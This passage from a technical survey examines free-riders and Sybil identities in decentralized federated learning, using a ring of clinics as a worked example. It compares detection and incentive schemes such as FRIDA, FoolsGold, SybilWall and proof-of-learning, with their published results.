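| Lazy clients | Digits (MNIST) | Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85.5% | 54.9% |
| 10% | 85.3% | 54.8% |
| 20% | 78.1% | 48.9% |
| 30% | 78.8% | 46.3% |

The clothing results are unreliable. Another table, with the same nominal share of lazy clients (20 per cent) and the same amount of noise, gives an accuracy of 57.4 per cent, which is higher than without any lazy clients. The two results for digits are much closer, at 78.1 and 78.4 per cent, so a loss of about seven points there is more credible.

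The noise that lazy clients add to disguise their copying can do more harm than the copying itself. When 20 per cent of clients were lazy, raising the variance of the noise from 0.01 to 0.3 cut accuracy on digits from 78.4 to 50.9 per cent. In Li and colleagues' bound on the model's error, the term for copying grows in proportion to the number of lazy clients, while the term for noise grows only with the square root of that number, because independent noise partly cancels out. But a lazy client also chooses how much noise to add, and adding too much can spoil the model it hoped to get.

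An earlier study, *When Federated Learning Meets Blockchain* (2020), found larger losses. When six of the 20 clients were lazy, performance fell by 22.1 per cent on images of clothing and 19.6 per cent on small photographs.

### What changes without a server

On the ring of clinics, free-riding mainly harms the free-rider's neighbours. With a server, if one clinic in ten returns the model unchanged, every clinic loses a tenth of the round's progress. On the ring, G's model makes up a third of F's average. If E, F and G start from the same model and G sends it back unchanged, F loses a third of its progress, while B, on the far side of the ring, loses nothing in that round.

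Once the models of its two neighbours, F and H, differ, G can skip training and send each neighbour the other's model. F and H have no link to each other, so neither can recognise the copy. The network loses G's data, but F and H still learn from each other, one round late. This does less harm than sending nothing, which would break the ring into a line.

G can also treat its neighbours differently from one another. *Competitive Advantage Attacks to Decentralized Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and Gong, 2023) presents an attack in which selfish peers send a specially crafted model to each of the others, so that their own models end up more accurate. This goes beyond free-riding because it deliberately holds the others back, but a free-rider like G could also send F fresh updates and H stale ones. If F and H then pooled their ratings, G would get a middling score that doesn't reflect how it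 treats either of them.

Taherpour and Wang (2026), in *Secure Decentralized Federated Learning via Gossip and Virtual Voting*, measured free-riding in a peer-to-peer network of 15 peers learning to recognise digits, where lazy peers replayed old updates. With an undefended training method, accuracy fell from 93.8 to 91.0 per cent as the target share of lazy peers rose from zero to 30 per cent. Raising the share of poisoners from 5 to 30 per cent reduced accuracy more, from 94.5 to 87.0 per cent. Every test of lazy peers also included some poisoners, so the effect of lazy peers alone remains unknown. The loss in the lazy-peer tests is smaller than in the two ledger studies, perhaps because replaying an old update adds no artificial noise, but the networks and models differ too much to be sure.

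### When does free-riding pay?

Suppose a round of training costs a clinic €100 in staff and computing time. Each clinic's update improves the shared model enough to be worth €40 to every clinic, including the one that trained. G's net gain then depends on how many of the other nine clinics train:

| Other clinics that train | G trains | G free-rides |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | €300 | €360 |
| 4 | €100 | €160 |
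| 0 | −€60 | €0 |

G is €60 better off free-riding, whatever the others do. The same is true of every clinic, so if each follows its own interest, nobody trains and each ends up with nothing instead of €300. Free-riding is rational here because a clinic pays the full cost of its update and receives only a tenth of the benefit. If G's update were worth €150 to G, it would train even if nobody else did.

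Sharing updates can become less worthwhile as training progresses. *Reputation-driven Cooperation in Lattice-based Decentralized Federated Learning through Evolutionary Game Theory* (Huynh, Vinh and colleagues, 2026) simulated peers on a grid, each with four neighbours. Half of the peers shared their work at the start. After each stage, every peer compared its payoff with that of a random neighbour and was more likely to copy the neighbour's strategy if the neighbour had done better. Sharing was worthwhile at first, when it improved the models quickly. As the models approached their best accuracy, the gains no longer covered the cost, and the proportion of peers sharing fell below 5 per cent. Average accuracy ended at about 70 per cent, compared with 82 per cent when the simulation added rewards and penalties based on reputation. The exact figures depend on the costs and rewards that Huynh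 and colleagues chose.

Peers also decide how much data to contribute. Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022), in *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, analysed this choice for participants that want high accuracy but have to pay for each example. One of their formulas for accuracy, with convenient numbers, is

accuracy = 0.95 − 2 / √m

where m is the number of labelled images. Suppose labelling 640 images costs a clinic as much as one percentage point of accuracy is worth to it. Working alone, it would stop at 1,600 images, where the next image adds less than it costs, and reach 90 per cent accuracy. If all ten clinics pooled 1,600 images each, they would reach 93.4 per cent. But once one clinic has supplied 1,600 images to a shared model, none of the others gains enough from another image to justify labelling it. The total stays at 1,600 and accuracy at 90 per cent,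 as if the clinics had never cooperated.

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that only the participant with the lowest costs contributes anything, which they call catastrophic free-riding. If the task is too expensive for any participant to attempt alone, nobody contributes. They also note that merely suspecting others of free-riding can make willing contributors give less.

The theorem assumes that everyone receives the full model regardless of contribution, and that all participants' data is equally useful. The second assumption fails for D. Without D's images, the shared model would perform badly on children's X-rays, so D has a strong reason to train. However, having unusual data doesn't give a peer a reason to share what it has trained. Without a server, D can train its own copy, keep the result, and send its neighbours an old model. The "defectors" in Huynh and colleagues' simulation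 likewise train for their own benefit and return only what they received.

Rewards for participation can make free-riding worse if clients can earn them by only appearing to contribute. *Tokenized Reward Systems for Federated Learning* (2026) examines a scheme that protects privacy by revealing only whether an update's quality score passes a threshold. Every client that passes gets the same reward. Late in training, random noise also passed, so clients could earn as much by submitting it as by doing honest work. Rewards can also discourage sharing. According to *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025), an earlier training network on the Bittensor blockchain gave the whole reward to the winner, which encouraged participants to hoard their models.

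Peers have less reason to free-ride when they expect to meet again. Zhang, Ma and Chen (2021), in *Enabling Long-Term Cooperation in Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, showed that the threat of punishment in later rounds can turn some free-riders into at least partial contributors. In the clinic example, G saves €60 by skipping a round. If the others would shut it out of the next round on catching it, G risks losing €300, so free-riding pays only if the chance of being caught is below one in five.

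## Can peers detect or discourage free-riders?

A peer that looks for outliers will seldom catch a free-rider who submits a copied model. Honest training pulls each model towards its owner's data, so a copy can be closer to the other models than an honest one is, and scores that reward similarity tend to favour the free-rider.

### A high score for doing nothing

RepuNet, the scoring module that each peer runs for itself, can miss a free-rider that sends back old models. Suppose G skips training and sends F the model that F sent it a round earlier. F has trained since then, but one round usually changes a model only a little, so G's similarity score will be close to 1. The metric for changed parameters has only an upper limit, so F penalises a neighbour whose model has changed more than usual, but not one whose model has hardly changed. G also sends the normal number of messages and has no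 reason to be late, since it didn't train.

In the published example, the neighbour was still honest in round 6 and scored 0.82 on similarity and 0.85 overall. If it had then started returning copies, its similarity might have risen to 0.99. Similarity would have received most of the weight, raising the overall score towards 0.99. This is an inference from the formulas. Marroqui Penalva and colleagues leave passive participation out of scope and did not test it.

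A lower limit on changed parameters would help only a little, because honest peers' models also change less as training nears its end, and a free-rider can exceed any limit by adding noise.

Krum and similar filters have the same problem, because they keep the models closest to the rest and the delta weights attack produces an update likely to lie near the middle. Lin and colleagues note that defences that trust the largest group of similar updates fail against the attack for this reason.

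### Testing whether an update helps

OpenCLAW-Nexus avoids this blind spot by testing accuracy on a public benchmark. An unchanged model cannot raise accuracy, and random noise usually lowers it. The test also catches a peer that trains on irrelevant data to appear active.

Testing updates on a validation set doesn't catch a peer that copies a good update, because the copy improves the model as much as the original does. A free-rider can also often pass the test by repeating the previous round's change. Lin and colleagues expect this to get past most checks that use a validation set, because parameters change little from round to round after the first few passes. Late in training, the test also becomes less useful for identifying honest peers, because their updates hardly raise accuracy by then.

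Some free-riders train on only a handful of examples. *Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy* scores updates by their entropy, roughly a measure of how many independent directions they contain, and flags clients with outlying scores. The method needs no test data and doesn't rely on how much data clients say they have. With one free-rider among five clients, it sometimes flagged honest clients early in training but worked better later.

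### Looking for signs of forgery

A forged update can resemble honest ones in its overall direction and still differ in its finer statistics. Lin and colleagues designed the first detector for such differences, STD-DAGMM, in 2019. It processes each update in three steps:

- A neural network called an autoencoder compresses the update to a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct it.
- The detector combines those few numbers with two measures of the reconstruction error and the standard deviation of the values in the update.
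- A statistical model learns which combinations are common and gives unusual ones a high "energy". The server treats clients with high energy as suspects.

Lin and colleagues added parts to their detector as simpler versions failed. They simulated 100 clients, including one free-rider, learning to recognise digits. An autoencoder alone missed a free-rider that sent small random numbers. It reconstructed that update better than any honest one, perhaps because values so close to zero are easy to memorise. Adding the statistical model solved this, but the combined detector still missed delta weights early in training if the server applied only a small part of each average update. The forged update was then much smaller than an honest one, so they added the standard deviation. The full detector also caught a free-rider that added noise to make its standard deviation look normal.

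With 20 free-riders among the 100 clients, no threshold separated them cleanly from honest clients. *FRIDA* (Recasens, Horváth and colleagues, 2024) later tested STD-DAGMM on 100 clients learning to recognise small photographs, and the results were worse. With ten free-riders, STD-DAGMM's F1 score ranged from 0.29 to 0.71, depending on their disguise. With 40, it was at most 0.05, whereas accusing all 100 clients would have scored 0.57.

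Nakamura also found scores near zero in some settings, possibly because the detector had been trained to recognise honest updates using data with a different distribution. If so, the same could happen in a real network whose data changes.

Nakamura's own detector, S2-WEF, looks for clients that forge an update by repeating the shared model's last change. During training, each client counts how often each parameter in one layer of the model changes by more than the average amount, and it sends these counts with its update. The server has every past shared model, so it can work out the counts this forgery would produce and flag clients whose counts are similar. To catch other forgeries, it also compares the clients' counts with one another.

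In the main tests, one client in ten trained honestly for two rounds and then began to free-ride. S2-WEF reached an average F1 score of at least 0.90 in 39 of 40 combinations of dataset, data distribution and attack. The remaining combination averaged 0.86, mostly because in one of five runs an honest client's counts happened to resemble the forgery.

The older detector on which Nakamura built adds up each client's counts over all rounds. In tests where 30% of clients began free-riding after two honest rounds, it scored only between 0.17 and 0.41 on digits. The honest rounds masked the later free-riding, much as a long good record protects a peer in OpenCLAW-Nexus. S2-WEF avoids this by judging each round separately.

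S2-WEF needs an honest server, an honest majority and one shared model. On the ring of clinics, F has never seen H's model, so it can't work out what G would send if G copied that model. STD-DAGMM has to learn what is normal from many updates, but F receives only two.

### Looking for traces of real data

Recasens and colleagues look for direct evidence of training. Their system, FRIDA, uses techniques that attackers developed to extract private information from models. Training on data leaves traces of that data in the model, so an update without such traces probably comes from a free-rider.

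Two of FRIDA's four tests use membership inference, which determines whether a model has trained on a given example. Each round, the server sends all clients the same 100 labelled examples, called canaries, and asks them to train on these after their own data. It then runs one of two checks:

- The loss test measures the error of each client's model on the canaries. A client that skipped them will have an unusually high error.
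- The cosine test calculates how training on each canary would change the model and compares this with the client's update. It does the same with examples that the client never received. If the update matches both groups equally well, the client probably didn't train.

The other two tests use property inference, which estimates facts about a whole dataset. From the last layer of an update, the server estimates the client's mix of labels, for example what share of its images show cats. This requires no canaries and no extra work from clients:

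- The consistency test compares each client's estimated mix with its mix in the previous round. Honest clients' estimates vary by similar amounts, while those of free-riders tend to vary less.
- The diversity test checks whether a client's mix is simply a blend of the network's average mix and a perfectly even one. Noise produces an even mix and copying produces the average, so a free-rider's mix fits this description better than an honest client's does.

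The table shows F1 scores for detecting one free-rider among eight clients, where the free-rider imitated the size and spread of honest updates. A method that accused all eight clients would score 0.22. CIFAR-10 contains photographs in 10 categories, and CIFAR-100 contains photographs in 100.

| Test | CIFAR-10, similar data | CIFAR-10, very different data | CIFAR-100, similar data | CIFAR-100, very different data |
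|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on canaries | 0.94 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| Cosine with canaries | 0.86 | 0.34 | 0.96 | 0.11 |
| Consistency of labels | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.97 | 0.66 |
| Diversity of labels | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Size of update (for comparison) | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.92 |

All four tests did well when clients had similar data. When the data differed greatly, measuring the size of the update beat three of them on both datasets. The 0.11 for the cosine test is unreliable, because the same test scored 0.73 with two free-riders. Only the diversity test did well throughout, which makes sense because an honest client with unusual data is hard to mistake for an average one. This could help D, the children's clinic, which most similarity scores penalise. But the outlier rule flags deviations in either direction, so D could still be flagged for being too distinctive.

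The cosine test did best in the larger network of 100 clients with similar data. It scored at least 0.90 whether 10, 20 or 40 of the clients were free-riders, because it checks each client separately and doesn't need an honest majority.

A free-rider can also train only on the canaries. This would take about 7 per cent of the work done by an honest client, which in FRIDA's default set-up makes one pass over 4,000 of its own images and three over the 100 canaries. Recasens and colleagues found that the loss test detects this kind of free-riding but the cosine test does not. They expect the label tests to detect it too.

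A peer on the ring would struggle to run any of these tests. To use canaries, A would need labelled X-rays that it is allowed to share, but its own belong to its patients. The loss test and both label tests depend on comparing many clients. A has only two neighbours, B and J, and their two scores are always equally far from their average, so A would have to accuse both or neither. The label tests also compare updates with a shared starting model, which the ring doesn't have.

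### How privacy protection hides the evidence

FRIDA works because updates leak information about the training data. If A can estimate B's mix of labels, A can check whether B trained, but A also learns what share of B's patients have pneumonia. Hiding this information to protect the patients also removes some of the evidence A could use to detect free-riding.

Differential privacy is one form of protection, in which each client limits the size of its update and adds enough noise to obscure the influence of any single example. Recasens and colleagues tested this with eight clients that had similar data, one of them a free-rider. Even at the weakest of three levels of protection, the loss test scored between 0.04 and 0.23 and the cosine test between 0.20 and 0.25, about the same as accusing every client. The consistency test still scored between 0.57 and 0.98 across all levels. The diversity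 test scored at least 0.88 against two disguises but no more than 0.39 against the third, which repeats the last change with added noise. Recasens and colleagues call the label tests robust to privacy noise, but the diversity test's robustness depends on the disguise.

Lin and colleagues found that another version of differential privacy made free-riders easier to catch. In this version, the server adds noise to the combined model, and clients take part only in randomly chosen rounds. The last two models a free-rider received are therefore several rounds apart, so an update forged from the difference between them is unusually large. STD-DAGMM caught all 20 free-riders among the 100 clients. Detection was easier because of the gaps in participation, and a free-rider could reduce this advantage by scaling down its forged update.

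Secure aggregation hides more than noise does. It reveals only the sum of the updates, so none of these detectors can inspect a single client's contribution. Recasens and colleagues suggest using two servers, one that holds the clients' identities and another that receives their updates without names. The clinics would have to find two operators they trust not to pool what they know, which brings back much of the central authority they wanted to avoid.

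### Can a peer prove that it trained?

A peer could supply proof of its training instead of leaving others to search for evidence. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed a way to do this for ordinary machine learning. The trainer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, at regular intervals and records which examples it used between them. A verifier then repeats the training for some of the intervals. As *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) explains, the verifier accepts the proof if each recomputed checkpoint is close enough to the recorded one. If there are ten intervals and the verifier checks two, it repeats a fifth of the training.

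The proof includes the training data, because the verifier needs it to repeat the training. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) suggests using such proofs in federated learning when a model's owner distributes the work to others. That can work if the owner is allowed to see the data, but the clinics keep their X-rays on site so that nobody else sees them.

The proofs can also be forged, or "spoofed", so that they pass verification with less work than honest training. In one attack, the forger takes a finished model, trains honestly for a few steps, and then constructs artificial examples that make a single further step produce the finished model. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) explains that the forger can still save work overall, despite the computation needed to construct the examples. A free-rider could use such an attack to claim that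 it had trained a model it copied.

*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) assumes that cheaters are rational and aims only to make forgery unprofitable. This assumption suits free-riders better than poisoners, who may accept a loss to do damage.

Zero-knowledge proofs can keep the data private because they let someone prove a statement without revealing anything else. *Zero-Knowledge Proof-Based Consensus for Blockchain-Secured Federated Learning* (2025) uses them to let clients prove how accurate their models are without showing the models. In *Zero-Knowledge Federated Learning* (2025), Wang, Jin and colleagues let a server select clients using similar proofs. However, a free-rider could submit a proof for a good model it had received from someone else, because proving that a model is accurate doesn't show who trained it. The first system also relies on a trusted party to publish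 the task, supply the test data and help make the proofs. Producing and checking such proofs takes considerable computation, according to *Modular Federated Learning* (2025).

Even a proof that G did the training would not show that the data was real. G could train exactly as required on invented X-rays and still produce a valid proof.

Another option is trusted hardware, an isolated part of a processor that runs a program and signs the result. *Towards Verifiable Federated Learning* (Zhang and Yu, 2022) describes a system called TrustFL, in which clients train inside such hardware and a server makes spot checks. Each client must state which rounds it completed before it learns which ones the server will check, so it can't train only in those rounds. It must also use different data in each round, which makes a recycled update easier to spot. If a client skipped a fifth of its rounds but claimed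 them all, ten random checks would have about an 89 per cent chance of exposing it. Peers could check one another this way too, but every clinic would need suitable hardware and would have to trust its manufacturer.

### How good does detection have to be?

A detector can discourage free-riding without catching every free-rider. In the earlier example, G earned €300 from a round by training and €360 by free-riding, and a one-in-five chance of losing the next round was enough to cancel the extra €60.

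That calculation left out false accusations. Suppose the others catch a free-rider with probability c and wrongly accuse an honest clinic with probability f. G can then expect:

- €300 + (1 − f) × €300 over two rounds if it trains in the first
- €360 + (1 − c) × €300 if it free-rides in the first

A clinic is better off training than free-riding only if c − f is greater than 0.2, where c is the share of free-riders the detector catches and f is the share of honest clinics it wrongly accuses. A detector that catches half of all free-riders and accuses one honest clinic in ten would meet this condition, since c − f would be 0.4. A detector that accuses everyone would catch every free-rider, but it would give clinics no reason to train because honest clinics would receive the same punishment.

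### Giving to those who give

Peers can also reward contributions directly by sharing most with those who share with them. Herath, Mahangade and Bagchi (2025), in *A Lightweight Reputation-Based Mechanism for Incentivizing Cooperation in Decentralized Federated Learning*, designed such a scheme at Purdue University for devices that can send only a few models per round. Each peer i keeps a table with four values for every other peer j, written here as fractions:

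- The sharing rate Q is the number of models that j has sent to i, divided by the number that i requested.
- The request value R is one minus the fraction of rounds in which j asked i for a model. Frequent requests lower it.
- The own-request value O is one minus the fraction of rounds in which i asked j for a model.
- Trustworthiness T is the fraction of j's models that i kept after using a version of Krum to discard outliers.

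When i decides whom to ask for a model, it ranks the others by

P = (a · T + (1 − a) · O) · Q

When several peers ask i for its model, it ranks them by

S = (b · T + (1 − b) · R) · Q

and sends the model to as many of the highest-ranked as it can. The weights a and b lie between 0 and 1.

Suppose all ten clinics can exchange models, and B and G both want A's. B has sent A nine of the ten models it asked for, A has kept eight of those nine, and B has asked for A's model in half the rounds. G has sent one of ten, which A kept, and has asked for A's model in every round. With b = 0.5, B scores (0.44 + 0.25) × 0.9 = 0.63 and G scores (0.5 + 0) × 0.1 = 0.05, so A sends its model to B first. A peer that never sends anything scores zero because Q multiplies the whole formula.

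Herath and colleagues tested the scheme on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 20 peers (five selfish) and with 50 peers (ten selfish). Every peer could request eight models per round. Honest peers could send five, and selfish peers could send zero to four, depending on the experiment. In every case, honest peers received more models than selfish peers and ended up with more accurate ones. The more models selfish peers could send, the more they received and the better their own models became. Giving more weight to trustworthiness, up to b = 0.5, widened the gap in models received.

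The results depend on honest peers having too little capacity to meet every request. In the smaller network, 15 honest peers could send 75 models per round, while all 20 peers together could request 160, so honest peers had to turn many requests down and used the ranking to choose which. If they had been able to serve everyone, selfish peers would have received models too, because the scheme has no minimum score. Limited capacity also lowers honest peers' scores, because when B runs out of capacity and turns A down, B's sharing rate with A falls just as if B had refused out of selfishness.

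The selfish peers in these tests sent too few models. A free-rider that sends plenty of copies would do better. Its sharing rate could be 1, and A might keep every copy because the trustworthiness score comes from a similarity filter. If it asked for A's model in half the rounds, it would score (0.5 + 0.25) × 1 = 0.75 and rank above the honest B.

In *CYCle* (Tastan, Horváth and Nandakumar, 2025), each peer judges others' contributions by how useful they are to it. Peers exchange information about their models' predictions, and each peer checks on its own labelled data whether learning from another's predictions would push its model in the same direction as the correct labels do. It gives the other peer a higher reputation the better the two match, and that reputation is also the probability that it shares with that peer. The method needs neither a public benchmark nor an honest majority.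 However, a peer that passed on predictions from a good model trained by others could still earn a high reputation. The experiment that Tastan and colleagues call a free-rider study doesn't test this, because its misbehaving peer trained on wrong labels.

CYCle spread the benefits more evenly than federated averaging with a server, but was less accurate. In a test with five peers, one of which held 60 per cent of the data, its average accuracy was 76.7 per cent, compared with 90.2 per cent for federated averaging. The peer with the most data did worse under federated averaging than it would have done alone, but CYCle left every peer better off, so even the largest contributor had a reason to stay.

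### Letting newcomers in

In the Purdue scheme, all values start at zero, so every peer begins with the same score and the formulas give no way to choose among them. Herath and colleagues state no rule for breaking ties or admitting newcomers. Once some peers have exchanged models, they score above zero and rank ahead of those that haven't.

Suppose a new clinic, K, joins in round 50. Nobody has asked it for a model, so its sharing rate is zero and it ranks last both as a requester and as a supplier. As long as the other peers each know eight suppliers with positive scores, they have no reason to ask K, and K can't raise its sharing rate until somebody does. An honest peer that had bad luck in the first rounds could get stuck in the same way. The formulas don't distinguish K from a peer that has refused every request. This does remove the benefit of whitewashing, because a free-rider that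 returns under a new name starts at the bottom.

CYCle makes all peers share every few rounds, whatever their reputations, which gives newcomers a chance to participate. Tastan and colleagues introduced this rule so that peers could reassess one another, and because a peer might otherwise stop sharing with a deserving partner. The rule also guarantees that free-riders occasionally receive what other peers share.

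*MultirepFL* (2026), a master's thesis from Aalborg University, addresses free-riding and newcomers in a marketplace on the Ethereum blockchain that anyone can join. It keeps one reputation for general honesty and another for each type of task, so a peer can't build a reputation on easy tasks and use it to get valuable ones. In tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, free-riders' selection rate for the type of task they targeted fell from 75.5 to 26.5 per cent. A "queue value" gives newcomers a real chance of selection and keeps established peers from taking every place.

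*Dynamic behavior assessment protocol for secure Decentralized Federated Learning* (Khan, Gomes and Svetinovic, 2023) describes a protocol in which peers rate the quality of one another's updates, and those that change their behaviour for personal gain are expelled. In tests where such peers made up 10 to 40 per cent of the network, the protocol took two rounds to expel them. Expelling peers this quickly limits how long they can free-ride, but it leaves less time to tell a free-rider from an honest clinic that has had two bad rounds.

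Expulsion is also less effective if a peer can easily return. An expelled free-rider can create one or more new key pairs, and a marketplace that gives every newcomer a fair chance will give each new identity that chance too.

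## Can fake identities be recognised by the models they send?

A party that can return under a new name after an expulsion can also take part under several names at once. In an average with equal weights, S Sybils beside ten honest peers hold S / (10 + S) of the weight:

| Sybils beside ten honest peers | Sybils' share of the average |
|---|---|
| 2 | 17% |
| 5 | 33% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 15 | 60% |

If the weights depend on dataset size, each Sybil can also declare more images than it has. The attacker doesn't need to train a model for every identity, because all of them can send the same one.

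Sybils with a small share of the total weight can still corrupt a model if few honest peers have the relevant data. In *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) gave each of ten honest clients the images of a single digit, then added Sybils that trained on 1s labelled as 7s. The final model misclassified 35.9 per cent of 1s as 7s with one Sybil, and 96.2 per cent with two. Two Sybils held only 17 per cent of the total weight, but just one honest client had any 1s, so they outweighed it two to one on that digit. Accuracy on the other nine digits fell only from 90.2 to 88.8 per cent. D, the children's clinic, is in the same position as the client with the 1s, so two Sybils could undo what the model learns from D about children.

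Robust aggregation works only if bad updates are a minority, and an attacker who can create identities at will can send enough bad updates to outnumber the good ones. If 15 of 25 peers send the same value for a parameter, that value is the median.

Krum, which selects the model with the smallest total distance to its nearest neighbours, fails for a similar reason. With ten honest peers and five identical Sybils, Krum compares each model with its eight nearest. An honest model can be compared with eight of the nine other honest models, but a Sybil has only four copies, so its eight nearest must include four distant honest models. Krum therefore selects an honest model. With ten Sybils, Krum can allow for at most eight bad models, so it compares each model with its ten nearest. For a Sybil, these are nine copies at distance zero and one distant honest model, while for an honest model they are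 the nine other honest models, each at some distance, and one distant Sybil. Krum selects a Sybil because its total distance is lower.

### FoolsGold: suspecting updates that are too alike

Fung and colleagues designed a defence, FoolsGold, that distrusts updates for being too similar instead of too different. They reasoned that honest clients have different data and so send different updates, while Sybils working towards the same goal send similar ones. After each round, the server calculates a weight for every client:

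1. It adds up all the updates the client has sent so far. Single updates vary by chance, because training uses randomly chosen examples, but the sum shows the client's general direction.
2. It compares every pair of sums by cosine similarity, focusing on the parameters that most affect the model's answers.
3. It "pardons" clients that resemble a Sybil by accident. When it scores client i against a client j whose highest similarity to anyone is greater than i's own, it multiplies their similarity by the ratio of i's highest to j's.
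4. It subtracts each client's highest remaining similarity from 1, then rescales the results so that the best client gets 1.
5. It applies the formula ln(α / (1 − α)) + 0.5 to each result α and cuts off the answer at 0 and 1. In effect, results below about 0.38 become 0 and those above about 0.62 become 1.

Suppose G and H are Sybils with a similarity of 0.98, while A is honest and has a similarity of 0.30 to G and 0.25 to H:

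| | A | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest similarity | 0.30 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| After pardoning | 0.09 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Subtracted from 1 | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Rescaled | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Final weight | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last step matters even though G and H already have so little weight, because many Sybils can together outweigh the honest clients. In their largest test, Fung and colleagues set 990 Sybils against ten honest clients. At 0.02 each, the Sybils would have had a total weight of about 20, twice that of the honest clients. FoolsGold stopped the attack only with the last step. Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that averages several models, failed once Sybils made up more than a third of the clients, even though Fung and colleagues supplied it with the number of Sybils.

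FoolsGold did worst against a single poisoner, because no other attacker was sending similar updates. Fung and colleagues suggest combining it with Multi-Krum for that case. FoolsGold also needs an honest server that can read every update, so it can't be used with secure aggregation.

Honest clients can look like Sybils too. In one test on records of network intrusions, FoolsGold penalised an honest client as if it were colluding with the attacker. A free-rider could cause the same mistake wherever peers can read one another's updates. If G copies D's update every round, their similarity will be close to 1, and FoolsGold's formulas will give both a weight of zero. The network would then lose D's data, which is its only data on children.

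### When Sybils stop looking alike

In *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026) compared FoolsGold with robust aggregation on medical data. They divided 546,028 admissions from MIMIC-IV, a database of one hospital system's patient records, among ten simulated hospitals. The hospitals differed greatly in size, and their death rates ranged from 0.11 to 10.5 per cent. The task was to predict which patients would die in hospital.

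The study uses a single aggregator that receives every update, which makes defence easier than in a peer-to-peer network. Sybils joined in round 10 of 50, and each claimed a dataset of average size. Tertulino and colleagues measured the model's AUC, the chance that it assigns a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and plain averaging gave about 0.87 without an attack.

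When all the Sybils sent the same random numbers, the score for plain averaging fell to 0.83 with two Sybils and 0.57 with five. The median still scored 0.892 with five Sybils, a third of the participants. With ten, half of the participants, the median produced a model that gave every patient the same risk. FoolsGold scored 0.888 however many Sybils there were, even with 15, because it gave identical updates no weight.

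FoolsGold failed when the Sybils varied their updates enough. The honest hospitals were all learning from related medical data, so their updates resembled one another more than the Sybils' did, and FoolsGold penalised the hospitals instead. Five Sybils' share of the weight rose from about a third in round 10 to all of it by round 26. The AUC fell to 0.464, slightly worse than random guessing.

In another test, the Sybils trained on real records with the outcomes swapped, so that patients who died counted as survivors and the reverse. The table shows the AUC with ten Sybils of each kind:

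| Rule | Identical random updates | Slightly varied | Strongly varied | Swapped outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.19 |
| Krum | Below 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| FoolsGold | 0.89 | 0.89 | Failed | 0.89 |

Variation that helps Sybils get past FoolsGold makes them less effective against Krum, because they no longer form a tight cluster. It also reduces their influence on the median, because their differences partly cancel out. Swapping the outcomes did the most damage to the median and Krum. An AUC of 0.11 means that the model ranked patients almost backwards. But Sybils that train from the same model towards the same wrong answers produce similar updates, and FoolsGold kept their share of the weight below 4 per cent in every round. With only five such Sybils, the median and Krum also withstood the attack, with AUCs of 0.88 and 0.89.

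At least one of Krum and FoolsGold held up in every column of the table, but a server can't know in advance which it will need. An attacker that knows the rule can tailor its updates to it. Tertulino and colleagues also gave the robust rules an advantage by setting them to the true number of Sybils, as far as each rule allowed. The random updates in the first three columns were much larger than honest ones, so a simple limit on update size also stopped up to ten identical Sybils. Each average comes from three to five runs, which is enough to show the collapses but not to rank the rules that held up. The study's own remedy is an identity gate that admits only hospitals with an accepted credential.

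Privacy protection can also make Sybils less alike. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Sybil Attacks on Differential Privacy based Federated Learning*, point out that the noise added for differential privacy masks each client's update, which makes Sybils harder to detect. Their defence has clients report the size of the model's errors and excludes updates that seem to increase them. But Sybils can file false reports, so this check also becomes less reliable as their number grows.

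### What a peer can't compare

FoolsGold can detect Sybils by their similarity only if it receives models from at least two of them. In the ring of clinics, if B is a Sybil and J is honest, A has no second Sybil model to compare with B's. Werthenbach and Pouwelse (2023), in *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning*, ran FoolsGold in a peer-to-peer network and found that its protection depended heavily on which nodes were linked.

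A also can't work out how B's training changed the model. A server can subtract the shared starting model from whatever a client returns, but on the ring, B starts from its own average, which includes a model from C that A has never seen. Suppose B sends a model in which one parameter is 5.0. Training raised it by 1.0 if B started from 4.0, but lowered it by 1.0 if B started from 6.0.

B could tell A which model it started from, but A would have to trust that claim. Sybils that all send the same model could claim different starting points and so appear to have made unrelated changes. Werthenbach and Pouwelse note that sharing the training data would let A check the claim but would compromise privacy.

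### SybilWall: passing signed histories along

Werthenbach and Pouwelse adapted FoolsGold to DFL in a system called SybilWall. It compares whole models instead of changes to them, so it doesn't need to know which model a peer started training from. It also lets peers pass on what they have received, a technique known as gossip, so that they can compare their neighbours' models with those of peers further away.

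Each peer keeps a running total of all the models it has produced, called its history. It signs this history cryptographically and, every round, sends each neighbour its own signed history and one other peer's. The neighbour subtracts the sender's previous history from the new one to recover the latest model. The signatures prevent peers from altering the histories they pass on, for example to make two honest peers look like Sybils.

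Suppose an attacker connects Sybil X to clinic A and Sybil Y to clinic C, so that neither clinic sees both. C can still pass Y's history to clinic B, which can pass it to A. A then finds that X and Y are nearly identical and cuts X's weight. A uses distant peers' histories only for such comparisons and still averages only its own model and those of its neighbours. It always gives its own model full weight because it knows how that model was trained.

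A peer chooses at random which history to pass on, but favours those that have travelled less far. The weight of a history that has travelled d steps is

λe^(−λd)

Werthenbach and Pouwelse set λ to 0.8, so each extra step makes a history 55 per cent less likely to travel further. Peers therefore learn most about Sybils in their own part of the network.

How well this works depends on the average number of links to Sybils per honest peer. Werthenbach and Pouwelse distinguish three attacks:

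- In a dense attack, every honest peer has at least two Sybil neighbours and can compare them directly.
- In a distributed attack, the average is below two, so some honest peers have only one Sybil neighbour or none. They need gossip to find a match.
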